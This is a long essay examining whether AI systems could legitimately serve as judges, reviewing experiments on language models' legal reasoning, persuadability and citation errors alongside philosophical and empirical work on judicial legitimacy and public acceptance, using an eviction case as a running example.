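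That explanation accounts for only part of the gap. Wyoming's rule leaves no discretion, yet the judges departed from it too. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. Computertrends also reports that the judges, like the model, did not favour the more sympathetic party, which one would expect them to do if they were bending the law to reach humane results. With only two states to choose from, 52% is about what random choice would produce, and Posner acknowledged in his lecture that some judges had made factual or legal mistakes. Federal judges usually have clerks to work through technical questions like this one, so the test may also have measured them on a task they rarely do unaided.

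GPT-5's perfect score should also be discounted somewhat. Klerman and Spamann had already run and described their experiment, so GPT-5's training text may have included it. More importantly, a standard with one agreed answer works much like a rule. Once the researchers had settled that South Dakota's standard means the shared home state, the model only had to find that state. Nobody has settled what "out of proportion to the debt" means for a family with a child in treatment, so the experiment is little evidence of how GPT-5 would handle the eviction.

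Other models' scores on the same question ranged from 50% to 100%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 92%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 79%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 only 50%. So not every language model applies the law with strict accuracy. GPT-4.1's low score is not evidence that it is a humane judge, because confusion could explain the score just as easily.

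### Law, justice and consistency

Posner thinks models are formalists because they learn from the formal reasons in published opinions, which he calls the "official story" of law, and have no access to whatever else influenced the judges. The summary that Claude drafted goes further and describes this formalism as deeply embedded in GPT-4o's architecture.

A much larger study makes the architecture claim hard to believe. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. Each experiment used short invented cases in which following the rule could conflict with doing justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and the same models disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice,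 while people balanced the two.

The models can evidently produce rulings based on fairness, but they were bad at weighing fairness and the law together, as a proportionality test requires. An AI judge might only calculate the arrears if told to "apply the law", and might make a ruling that the statute does not allow if told to "be fair". Katz and Zamir found that asking a model to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made it somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people. Posner and Saran had no success with similar instructions, so the effect probably depends on the model and the case. Making the models give reasons changed little, so a duty to write reasons may not make a machine reconsider its decision.

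The models also varied much less than people did from one decision to the next. This consistency is an advantage, but Katz and Zamir also see drawbacks in it. One possible drawback is that if an AI judge gives too little weight to interrupted medical treatment, every family in that position loses, and no judge with a different view issues a conflicting ruling that an appeal court could notice.

The consistency may also be limited to a single model. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems. The researchers asked a classic question in the economics of law: whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the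 time. The systems were advising a party, not ruling on a case, and people also disagree about the moral side of the question. Still, if rulings differ between models in the same way, a court could change the outcome of thousands of cases by switching suppliers, without any change in the law.

### The better advocate

The packet in the war crimes appeal included briefs, but Posner and Saran did not vary how well each side argued. In a real court, one side often argues better than the other. For a hearing to be fair, both sides' arguments must be able to change the result, but the result should not depend on who could afford the better lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much the advocate's skill matters when a model is the judge.

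The researchers used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissent is a reasonable sign that competent lawyers can disagree about the answer. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total, covering both sides of every case. There were 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model with more or less room to reason. In each trial, a judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and had to name a winner.

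Because the advocates appeared at random on either side, each should win half its trials if skill makes no difference. Suttle and Lillis therefore define persuadability as the distance from an even split. If two advocates meet in n trials and win m₁ and m₂ of them, the score is |m₁ − m₂| / 2n. It is 0 when they win equally often and 0.5 when one always wins.

Over about 24,000 trials, every judge was persuadable. Stronger advocates typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The gap was usually widest when GPT-5.1 argued against GPT-4o. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, and the highest rate came with a DeepSeek model as judge.

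It isn't clear how much of this is a fault. Good advocates presumably win more often before human judges too, and the study has no human figure for comparison. These were hard cases without an agreed answer, so a judge that changed its mind was not necessarily wrong to do so. A low score doesn't guarantee quality, since a judge that picked winners at random would score close to zero. The lowest score in those pairings belonged to GPT-5-nano, a small model, on its minimal reasoning setting. In further tests, Suttle and Lillis found some evidence that at least some models resist persuasion because they can't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones.

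Stronger advocates help the judge if their advantage comes from finding points that weaker ones miss. To test this, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates in half the set-ups a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, which should have helped the weaker advocates catch up. For most of the judges, however, average persuadability changed by less than three percentage points. By the logic of the test, this suggests that much of the advantage lay in how an advocate presented its case, which includes sound structure as well as style.

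The tenant in the eviction case has no advocate, as far as the file shows. Her best argument is a note stapled to a form, while the landlord may have a lawyer with a good drafting tool. A judge that favours the better-written side would favour him before comparing the debt with the treatment. Suttle and Lillis also noticed that a model's choice of winner occasionally seemed to contradict the reasoning it had just given. A bailiff would have to enforce such an order, even though a human reader could question it.

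### Knowing the law and writing a judgment

A judge normally has to do more than pick a winner. Lawyers who want to join Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, take an exam that includes 50 multiple-choice questions on the law and a two-hour paper in which they write a judgment on a set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a smaller Polish model called Bielik on this exam. In some settings the models relied on their training, and in others a search system supplied them with legal texts.

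The models got satisfactory marks on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written paper, where they cited the wrong provisions, invented material and argued weakly. Karp and colleagues point to a similar result in Brazil, where models passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam but did poorly when they had to draft a legal petition.

In practice runs on five earlier exams, the researchers' measurements had looked fairly good. They also had a language model mark the written answers, and its marks often differed from the official examining committee's. Other research they review found that automated markers tend to favour long answers and can give different scores when the instructions are reworded. So a court could not safely certify an AI judge by having a second AI grade its judgments.

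AI did better in a more recent American study, but on a different task. Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, reports that sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 questions about contract law and then compared answers without knowing which came from a colleague and which from an AI. The AI's answer won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. The professors were judging explanations of the kind a tutor gives a student, where clarity matters a lot, and nobody's contract depended on them. The Polish test required candidates to find the right provisions, apply them to the facts and produce an order. The Stanford result does not overturn the Polish one, though it would be unwise to conclude from the Polish failure that today's models would also fail.

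### When no authority fits

Judges sometimes find that no earlier case settles the point before them, and honesty then requires them to say so in the judgment. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested whether models can do the same. Demir gave models passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case, with the holding (the point that the earlier case decided) blanked out, and asked them to choose the missing holding from a list. For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct option with a similar holding from another case, so that the right answer was "none of these".

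The six text-generating models chose a holding anyway in 38% to 86% of those passages, with Gemini 3.8 Flash lowest and GPT-4o-mini highest. Claude Haiku 5.5, a much newer model than GPT-4o-mini, chose one in 81% of them. Ordinary accuracy scores don't measure this weakness. Gemini 3.8 Flash was correct 88% of the time on the original version of the test, where the right holding is always on the list.

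Demir suspects that training causes this, because developers reward a model for answering but seldom for declining. He also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in only 30% of the altered passages, but it also answered "none" for 26% of the passages that did contain the right one. Whether abstention could serve as a safeguard depends on whether a court can accept some needless abstentions in exchange for fewer wrong answers.

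These figures come from cheap, fast models, mostly on low reasoning settings, doing one task in American law. A larger model with more time might do better, although Demir cites research in which training a model to reason sometimes made it worse at abstaining. His test also covers only one way that legal authority can be lacking, since a real precedent may have been overruled or come from the wrong jurisdiction.

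If no court had decided whether the eviction statute protects a child who did not sign the lease, a careful judge would say so and then choose between the possible readings. A model with the habit that Demir measured might instead cite the nearest case, perhaps one about a lodger, as if it settled the matter, which would make its order look better supported than an order that admitted the gap.

### How far the results have aged

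Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Demir's list already includes GPT-6 Luna. Posner and Saran did move to newer models, but they changed the case at the same time, so comparing their two studies can't show how much the models improved. The car accident test gives better evidence of a trend. GPT-4.1 scored 50% on it and GPT-5 scored 100%, so newer models probably make fewer errors where the law gives a settled answer.

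There is less reason to expect steady progress on false citations. Demir cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

### Foresight

None of these experiments asked a model what would happen after its ruling. Kleinberg and colleagues' bail algorithm is evidence that a machine can predict one consequence well, but they trained it on records of who came back to court. A language model deciding an eviction would have to predict the consequences without such training.

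In forecasting tournaments, entrants, who now include AI systems, assign probabilities to public events such as elections, and the organisers score them once the results are known. An AI that did well would show that it can weigh evidence about the future and judge how sure to be. That would matter more to a court interested in consequences than a high mark on a law exam.

It would still leave out the hardest part of the judge's problem, which is working out what difference her order will make. Tournament questions are about what will happen, but she has to compare the daughter's treatment if the family leaves with her treatment if they stay, and only one of those futures will occur. An AI could accurately forecast how many evicted children will miss hospital appointments and still be wrong about how many would have missed them without the eviction. Tournament questions also tend to concern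 events that many people write about, unlike one family's travel time to a hospital.

Researchers could test this by borrowing a method from the bail study. Where eviction cases are assigned to lenient and strict judges more or less at random, later differences between the two groups of tenants mostly reflect the judges' orders. Researchers could ask a model to predict those differences, then check its predictions against the tenants' hospital and housing records. This would measure how well the model predicts outcomes for groups of families, but not whether it was right about this family or understood what losing the flat would be like for them.

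The tests also gave the models files in which someone had already chosen which facts to include. The war crimes packet summarised the law, Suttle and Lillis supplied three paragraphs of facts per case, and Demir's passages were short excerpts. The eviction file has a column of missed payments, a stack of forms and a note attached to one of the forms. No experiment described here measures whether a model would pick out the note.

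## Does a legitimate ruling need a judge who understands it?

Suppose the tenant tells the bailiff that the machine had no idea what it was doing to her daughter. She might mean only that she wishes she had had a better judge. She might also mean that an order from such a judge has no claim on her. The second complaint is easier to assess as an argument:

1. A ruling is morally legitimate only if its maker can weigh the consequences that the law makes relevant.
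2. An AI judge may be unable to weigh them.
3. So an AI judge's ruling may lack moral legitimacy.

The argument concerns moral legitimacy, so neither a statute authorising the machine nor a survey of contented litigants would answer it.

American judges have voiced something like the first premise. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, commented on a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal how he used AI to help with a Texas election case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), Judge Edith Jones quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and added that the public must not perceive federal judges as outsourcing. These complaints are separate, because a court could address the public's perception by keeping quiet about its software without improving its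 judgment.

### Every ruling, or only some?

The strong version of the first premise is that a ruling is legitimate only if the judge understands how it will affect people, whether or not the law makes those effects relevant. A weaker version requires this understanding only where the law gives the judge discretion or sets a standard that depends on consequences.

We can test the strong version by replacing the proportionality clause with the fixed rule that orders eviction whenever arrears exceed 2,000. Even a judge who knows everything about the daughter's treatment would then have to decide by a comparison that a pocket calculator could do. Her understanding would play no part in the ruling, so it is hard to see why the ruling's legitimacy would depend on it.

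The best defence of the strong version is that a judge who understands what is about to happen can notice when a rule fails to serve its purpose. Perhaps the tenant owes 2,400 only because the landlord's bank rejected two of her payments. A judge who saw that could read "arrears" narrowly, postpone the hearing, or write in her judgment that the legislature should reconsider the rule. Posner and Saran had something similar in mind when they called judges' willingness to depart from rules a strength.

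But if the law lets the judge read a word narrowly or postpone a case, she has some discretion, and the weak version already applies. If the law doesn't allow this, she is replacing the legislature's rule with her own, which would need a separate justification. So the defence doesn't support the strong version, but it does show that the weak version covers more cases than one might expect, because few statutes are as mechanical as they look.

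Someone might also say that a tenant who is losing her home is owed a judge who understands what is being done to her, even if the result would be the same. This claim about respect has some force, but a human official could hear her out and explain the order without having made the ruling. People also put up with mechanical decisions when much less is at stake than in an eviction. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, notes that cities already depend on automated systems to issue citations for minor traffic violations. Few drivers complain that the camera doesn't understand how the fine will affect them.

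With the clause restored, the weak version is hard to deny, because a decider that can't compare the debt with the eviction's effects isn't applying the statute at all, even if its order discusses proportionality. The remaining dispute is whether weighing means producing the right response to the facts or is something that has to happen inside the judge.

### Judging the judge by its opinions

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argues that if a system reliably produces opinions that people find sound, courts should accept it as a judge regardless of how it produces them. He proposes the Modified John Henry Test, named after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. One program and, say, ten average human performers are given the same ten tasks, and experts grade the results without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as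 well as the average human. It doesn't have to beat the best judges, because a court can't fill every seat with them.

In a test of judging, the experts might be retired judges, who would say whether each opinion persuaded them that its result was right. Volokh chooses persuasion as the measure because experts disagree about which rulings are fair, wise or correct, so there is no answer key. A retired judge can still say whether an opinion convinced her, and she can take compassion into account if she thinks she should.

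He bases the machine's design on the same idea. For each possible result in a case, the machine writes the most persuasive opinion it can, then issues the one it estimates would most persuade the experts. In the eviction case, it would write one opinion ordering the eviction and another suspending it, and choose between them this way.

Volokh would introduce such a machine gradually, starting by having it write drafts for human judges. If the judges almost never had to change them, the court could "promote" the machine and stop checking each draft, much as a law firm stops reviewing every brief by an associate it has made a partner.

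Volokh applies the same reasoning to the judge's inner workings. In one hypothetical, Judge Hal follows rules of law that programmers have given it, while Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the binding precedents. If the experts find Robby's opinions more faithful to the law, Volokh would appoint Robby without worrying whether it "really" follows rules. Likewise, he thinks people want compassionate judgments and can get them from a judge without compassion.

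The legal scholars Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, whom Volokh answers, draw on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that a rule-follower takes part in a social practice and treats the rule as binding. In their view, a machine can't genuinely follow a community's rules because it has had no childhood and no life in that community. On this account, a machine can produce the text of a judgment without judging anyone, as an actor does when reciting one.

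A good AI judge differs from an actor reciting a ruling because its words would depend on the facts. A better criticism of AI judges is that much of a judge's work never appears in the written opinion. A human judge who read a note about a tenant's medical treatment might ask the tenant how long it will last and whether another hospital could take over. She might then see the legal question differently and go back for more facts. Experts who grade finished opinions can't tell whether the judge should have asked such questions.

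Volokh partly allows for this criticism. He treats fact-finding as a separate skill and proposes testing it with recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth. They could also let the contestants ask questions. So the criticism shows that grading opinions is not enough, but another test of performance might be.

Volokh's reliance on persuasion is a bigger problem. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, skilful presentation seemed to sway most of the AI judges. Volokh expects retired judges to do better, since they have spent decades resisting trained persuaders. They may, but a machine designed to be as persuasive as possible will use whatever sways its readers, even if it doesn't make the ruling sounder. The more closely its designers aim at persuasiveness, the less readers can judge the quality of a decision by how persuasive the opinion is.

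Persuasion is least reliable as a test when a machine is predicting consequences, and Volokh concedes much of this. Experts can say which forecast sounds more plausible, but a machine's success with them might only reflect their own errors. He still considers his test the best measure available, because people are no better at assessing the foresight of human judges. He gives up on a better measure too early, since his own fact-finding test uses cases where the truth is known, and what happened after an eviction can also be looked up. A court that wants to know whether a machine can foresee interrupted treatment should check its past predictions against hospital records.

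### Why obey a good opinion?

Even an AI judge that passed every test would need some right to the tenant's obedience. A law professor might write a better judgment than the court does, but nobody would have to leave their home because of it.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought of authority as a service. On his account, a body has legitimate authority over someone if following its directives would help her act better on the reasons that already apply to her than following her own judgment would. The body should base its directives on those reasons, and the directives then replace the reasons when she decides what to do. For example, two people who take a quarrel to an arbitrator would defeat the purpose if each then acted on their own view of who was right.

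Raz doesn't mention understanding in this part of his account. The landlord and the tenant both have reason to do what is proportionate, but each is badly placed to judge what that is because each has so much to gain. If they would come closer to a proportionate result by obeying the machine, it has a claim to be obeyed. That claim may cover only some questions. A system might have authority over how much rent is owed, which it hardly ever gets wrong, but not over whether the eviction is proportionate.

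Two other parts of the account are less favourable to machines. Raz held that a directive can have authority only if it is, or at least purports to be, someone's view of how people ought to act. Volokh says an AI judge has no "real views" and can be neither sincere nor insincere. If both are right, the eviction order might be excellent advice, but it could not bind anyone unless the machine's output at least counted as a view.

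The officials who adopted the system and declared its rulings binding have a view about the system but none about this family, so the view behind the ruling is hard to attribute to them. A legislature that passes a fixed rule has never heard of the tenant either, but it has at least decided what should happen to anyone who owes more than 2,000. Officials who have a machine apply a proportionality standard haven't decided what should happen to a family with a child in hospital, and on Volokh's account the machine has no view about it either.

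Raz also made an exception for matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly. A community might think that how much hardship a debt can justify is one of these matters, which would give it a reason to keep the decision with people even if the machine's answers were better. Whether evictions belong in that category is a political question that evidence about accuracy won't settle.

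### What a hearing requires

The tenant could also complain that nobody heard her. Fuller (1978) argues in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* that being heard is what makes a decision an adjudication. Voters take part in an election by voting, and traders take part in a contract by agreeing to it, while the parties to a lawsuit take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments to someone whose job is to attend to them. A judge at a livestock fair isn't adjudicating, even if he is impartial and works for the government, because the farmers have no right to present arguments to him.

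Fuller compares a voter who falls asleep in front of the television with a judge who sleeps through the lawyers' arguments, and holds that only the judge has failed in a duty. Since the parties can take part only by arguing, Fuller thinks the proceeding becomes a farce if the judge does not even pretend to decide rationally.

Whether the AI judge is asleep in this sense depends on what was wrong with the sleeping judge. One answer is that an argument needs an audience that can recognize how strong it is, and a machine that only processes words cannot do that. Another is that the arguments couldn't affect the result. The machine may do rather well by that standard, because it can process every attachment in the file, while a busy human judge may not open them.

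Fuller's text fits the second answer better, because he describes adjudication as giving institutional form to the influence of reasoned argument. A machine that rules for the better-written brief is responding to the quality of the writing instead of the reasoning. One whose choice of winner contradicts its own stated reasoning, as occasionally happened in Suttle and Lillis's trials, fails Fuller's requirement that the decision be able to "meet the test of reason". His account excludes both machines, but it gives no reason to exclude one that responds well to argument and experiences nothing.

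Fuller also thought that some problems are unsuited to any judge. He calls them "polycentric" and compares them to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. Suppose a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing, and nothing distinguishes that crossing from the others on the line. The railway may now have to build underpasses everywhere, and the construction accidents might kill more people than the crossings did. Only one injured person and the railway were in court, so nobody was there to raise this risk. Fuller adds that nearly every case is partly polycentric. The eviction case is too, because suspending such orders may lead landlords to ask for larger deposits from families with sick children.

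Fuller's limit is about who can take part in a case, so it would still apply even if a computer could model the web far better than a judge. The families who would face larger deposits aren't parties to the case, so they can't dispute the model's assumptions, and they would go unheard even if its forecast were perfect.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) want a judge to be not only attentive but also in a reversible role, liable to be judged in turn. They argue that this gives judging a "there but for the grace of God" quality and makes it a form of self-rule. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants themselves. They say, half jokingly, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

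Role-reversibility goes further than Spaak's requirement that a judge imagine herself in the tenant's position, because it must be possible for her to end up there. An AI judge would fail this test even if it understood the family's situation perfectly. A dull juror would pass it with very little understanding, so the objection doesn't depend on the second premise of the argument about understanding. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) accept this in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, where they present role-reversibility as a reason to keep some human judgment even if machines become better by every practical measure.

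However, not all human judges are exposed to the laws they apply. A judge who owns her house and earns a good salary is subject to the eviction statute, but she is unlikely ever to be evicted under it. The ideal suits a jury drawn from the public much better than it suits professional judges. If courts applied it strictly, they would have to disqualify many judges from housing cases.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that role-reversibility is necessary for democratic government when judges are human. But he thinks it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. For example, if the purpose is to stop judges from imposing burdens they will never bear, regularly checking whether poor tenants are treated more harshly might do more than a judge's theoretical risk of eviction. Ebrahimi Afrouzi later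 used the syntax monster to argue against AI judges, so he isn't rejecting this objection out of enthusiasm for them.

In a later paper, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. Volokh would answer that a court needs merciful results, which a machine could produce. The disagreement matters a good deal in criminal sentencing but less in the eviction case, because the tenant isn't asking for mercy. If the harm to her daughter is out of proportion to the debt, she is asking the court to use a power that the legislature created for cases like hers.

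### Changing the law to suit the machine

The arguments so far have treated the law as fixed, but Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, expect AI judges to change what people want from courts. They distinguish "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from "codified justice", which prefers standard treatment. They think AI will encourage a shift towards codified justice, because it offers efficiency and at least the appearance of impartiality, and will then benefit from that shift. As a review on Jotwell points out, they don't claim that codified justice is new. Volokh cites sentencing guidelines as an existing example of law that works much like an algorithm.

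Their prediction is a problem for anyone who relies on the weak premise. If AI judges are objectionable only where the law requires weighing, a legislature can remove the objection by deleting the clause that requires it. The AI judge could then evict the tenant without any failure of understanding, and families like hers would have lost a protection. A legislature is entitled to prefer a fixed rule, but it should choose one because it suits landlords and tenants better, not because the software can't handle the old clause.

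Re and Solow-Niederman raise four concerns about AI judges and connect each with an aspect of human judging: incomprehensibility with understanding, datafication with adaptation, disillusionment with trust, and alienation with participation.

The worry about incomprehensibility is that people won't understand the legal system, whether or not the machine understands them. Re and Solow-Niederman point out that a machine might write an explanation of its ruling that doesn't describe what the algorithm did. Volokh agrees but replies that human judges often don't know why they reached a decision either. Good supporting reasons may satisfy a lawyer who wants to know whether the order is defensible, but they won't help a tenant find out whether the note affected the decision.

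The worry about datafication is that a legal system that increasingly runs on data might adapt less well. A human judge may change her mind after thousands of reliable tenants lose their jobs in a financial crisis, while an AI judge might go on deciding as before. To address this, Volokh would replace AI judges about every three years and have the human evaluators test the new versions. He would give the evaluators staggered eighteen-year terms so that a passing public mood couldn't change the whole bench.

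Scheduled replacement is a poor substitute for the way judges revise the law, partly because three years would be a long time to wait for a better reading of the eviction statute. Fuller thought courts can handle unforeseen effects if later judges are free to reformulate a precedent when a new case exposes a problem. Crootof fears AI would make this harder, because translating rules into algorithms gives them a new kind of permanence in a legal tradition that is already slow to change. She thinks the danger remains even when humans and machines judge together.

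Disillusionment is the risk that the public will lose confidence in courts altogether. Companies that sell AI judges will have every reason to advertise the biases of human ones. Re and Solow-Niederman allow that some of this loss of confidence might be deserved, since robes and grand courtrooms can hide arbitrary decisions. Volokh thinks airing the flaws of both kinds of judge is good on balance.

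Alienation is close to Fuller's concern about participation. The tenant may submit every document correctly and still feel that the process had nothing to do with her. Re and Solow-Niederman also note that a human judge who expresses sympathy for the losing side can help that person accept the loss, while the same words from a machine may not. The concern about alienation is partly a prediction about how litigants will feel, which experiments can test.

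A defender of AI judges might reply that a machine doesn't need to understand a case if it can measure what the law means. Pruss and Allen (2025) attack a version of this view in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, which criticizes human judges who use language models to find the ordinary meaning of legal words. The American judge Kevin Newsom suggested that his colleagues consider doing so in a 2024 case about whether the term "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered an in-ground trampoline.

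Researchers have tried two ways of using a language model to interpret the textbook example of a sign that bans vehicles from a park. They can ask the model what percentage of the public would call a bicycle a vehicle, or measure how close the two words are in its numerical representation of language. Results from both methods correlate with a survey of 2,800 English speakers. Pruss and Allen argue that even if a model could predict ordinary people's answers well, a ruling based on its predictions wouldn't be objective, because deciding what a legal term covers is partly a decision about values. They say the ruling wouldn't be democratic either, because nobody enacted predicted popular usage as law.

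Their argument is even stronger for "out of proportion to the debt" than for "vehicle". Suppose a model predicts that 70% of people would call the eviction disproportionate. The statutory test is whether the eviction is disproportionate, so a court would still have to decide how much the 70% should count. Someone would also have to choose the model and word the question. The choice of model needs care, because the advice in the Vanderbilt contract experiment depended heavily on it.

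Critics have long said the same of human judges, as Pruss and Allen acknowledge. In 2022, for example, a Florida judge struck down a requirement to wear masks on public transport after choosing one of two dictionary meanings of "sanitation". So their argument doesn't prove that humans decide more objectively. But it does mean that a court that delegates the proportionality clause to a machine is delegating a judgment about values, and can't defend the machine as a measuring instrument.

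### Who has to prove it?

The second premise is only that an AI judge *may* be unable to weigh the consequences. Human judges may be unable to as well, and nobody concludes that their rulings may all be illegitimate. How much we can conclude from this possibility depends on who has the burden of proof and what they must prove.

Even Volokh, the best-known defender of AI judges, puts the burden of proof on the people who want to appoint them. He wants an AI judge to pass blind tests, and he suggests trying it first in arbitration, where both sides have consented. He also thinks that American courts would generally need a constitutional amendment before appointing one, which requires broad support. His opponents disagree with him about what proof would be enough.

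He thinks that equally good opinions should be enough, and that it makes no sense to prefer a carbon-based black box to a silicon-based one. But the same opinion can be better evidence of understanding when it comes from a human than when it comes from a machine. Few people could write sensibly about a child's interrupted treatment without understanding it, whereas a language model might write the same passage whether or not it could weigh the harm. The presumption that a human judge understands can turn out to be wrong, but it is still a reason to require more from the machine than well-written opinions.

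The court and its supplier also have better access to evidence, because they can run the system on a thousand altered files and the tenant can't. If she had to prove that the system couldn't weigh her daughter's treatment, she would nearly always fail, however bad it was.

The consequences of a mistake matter too. If a court puts efficiency first, it will use the system until someone shows that it can't do the job, and if the court is wrong to trust it, families will lose their homes under a statute meant to protect some of them. A court that puts the person judged first will keep human judges until someone shows that the system can do the job. The public may then pay for judges it didn't need, and everyone may wait longer.

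Waiting also hurts people, so the comparison is more balanced than it sounds. Criminal courts give the accused the benefit of the doubt against the state, but an eviction case has a private person on each side, and both are "the person judged". A landlord who needs the rent to pay a mortgage may suffer badly during a year's delay. Still, a court can repair some harms more fully than others. It can order the tenant to pay what she owes, though the landlord may never collect all of it, but it can't undo an interruption to the daughter's treatment.

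The doubt also affects every case at once, because a single system decides them all. Suppose a court is 90% confident that its system can weigh effects on a household, and 1,000 cases a year depend on that ability. On average, about 100 families would not get the proper weighing that the statute promises them, but there is a 90% chance that nearly all 1,000 get it and a 10% chance that perhaps none do. If many human judges decided the same cases, their failures would be scattered instead.

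A judge applying the eviction statute needs to find the relevant facts in a messy file, make predictions that match what later happens to families, and change the ruling when the harm changes. A court could test an AI system for all of this before giving it any tenant's case. Opponents of AI judges set the burden too high if they demand proof that the machine knows what losing a home is like. No evidence could satisfy that demand, and nobody can strictly prove that a human judge knows this either.

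No court has published such tests for proportionality decisions, and the experiments on language models are far from an adequate substitute. GPT-5's results on the car accident question provide much better evidence for fixed rules, so a court could reasonably begin to defend using an AI judge if the statute required evicting anyone who owes more than 2,000. If the statute included the proportionality clause, the court would be asking the tenant to bear the risk that the AI lacks an ability nobody has shown it to have.

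## Do people accept a ruling made by a machine?

Even if an AI judge passed every test of competence, the tenant might still refuse to accept its order. Courts can't send a bailiff to everyone who loses a case, so they depend on most losers to pay up or move out because a judge told them to, even when they dislike the ruling.

The psychologist Tom Tyler has spent much of his career studying why people accept court rulings. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) summarises his findings that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair, and that litigants who believe a court treated them fairly are more likely to recognise its authority and accept its decision. A fair procedure matters most to the person who loses, because winners usually accept the decision anyway.

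Two features of a procedure seem especially important. One is voice, the chance to put one's own side. People value it because it might change the result, but many still value it when it has little influence, because asking for their view treats them as members of the community. Voice stops working if they decide the hearing was a sham. The other is an explanation, which reassures the loser that the judge considered her arguments without bias. Specific explanations work better than vague ones.

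This research is about perceived legitimacy, so it leaves open whether people are right to feel fairly treated.

### The robot court experiments

Chen and colleagues tested whether these findings hold for a machine judge. Their first experiment, in September 2020, had 1,710 participants, chosen to match the US population in age, gender, race and politics. Each read one of three short stories about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In the first, John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudged lens. In the second, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he is awaiting sentencing for manslaughter after robbing a bank, where a frightened teller died of a heart attack.

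John loses every case in the study, getting no refund, no bail, or the maximum sentence. This design was sensible because if he had sometimes won, the results would partly have reflected how much people like winning.

The researchers then varied three things about how he lost:

- The decision came from a human or from an algorithm, and the story described both as highly competent.
- John had a hearing or he didn't. If an algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the story said that the algorithm could evaluate his credibility and emotions.
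- The decision was "interpretable" or it wasn't. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had mattered and how a different fact would have changed the result. Otherwise the reasoning was rigorous but too complex to describe in simple terms.

The flowchart offers more than a judge's written reasons usually do, because it shows how the decision came about.

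Participants rated their agreement that the procedure was fair, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). On average, they rated the algorithm 0.466 points lower than the human. A hearing raised ratings by 0.297 points and an interpretable decision by 0.305. The averages for the three stories, worked out from the regression that Chen and colleagues report, were:

| Story | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Gap |
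|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Manslaughter sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The gap looks wider where more was at stake, but the differences between the three gaps could easily be due to chance. The story made a much bigger difference than the type of judge. People thought an algorithm that gave John the maximum sentence was fairer than a human arbitrator who refused him a refund. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, but the stories differ in too many ways for the experiment to confirm this.

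In the first experiment, a hearing also seemed to add less when a machine was deciding. To check, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in March 2021 with 5,086 participants and only the bail story. This time the gap between human and algorithm was 0.578 points, while a hearing added 0.287 and an interpretable decision 0.295. A hearing again added somewhat less when an algorithm was deciding (about 0.23 points, against 0.36 for a human), but this difference too could be chance. Participants evidently still saw some value in a hearing before a machine.

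The two improvements, a hearing and an interpretable decision, add up to 0.582 points, almost exactly the gap between the AI and human judges. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting", meaning that a court could compensate for using an AI judge by adding procedures that people value. But the AI judge needed both improvements to match a human judge who offered neither, and a human judge who offered both still scored higher.

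So offsetting might work where the realistic alternative is a human who decides from the documents alone and gives no usable explanation, which is all some people with small claims can expect. If the tenant would otherwise have had ten minutes in front of a human judge, she would probably consider even a well-designed machine worse.

### Accuracy and thoroughness

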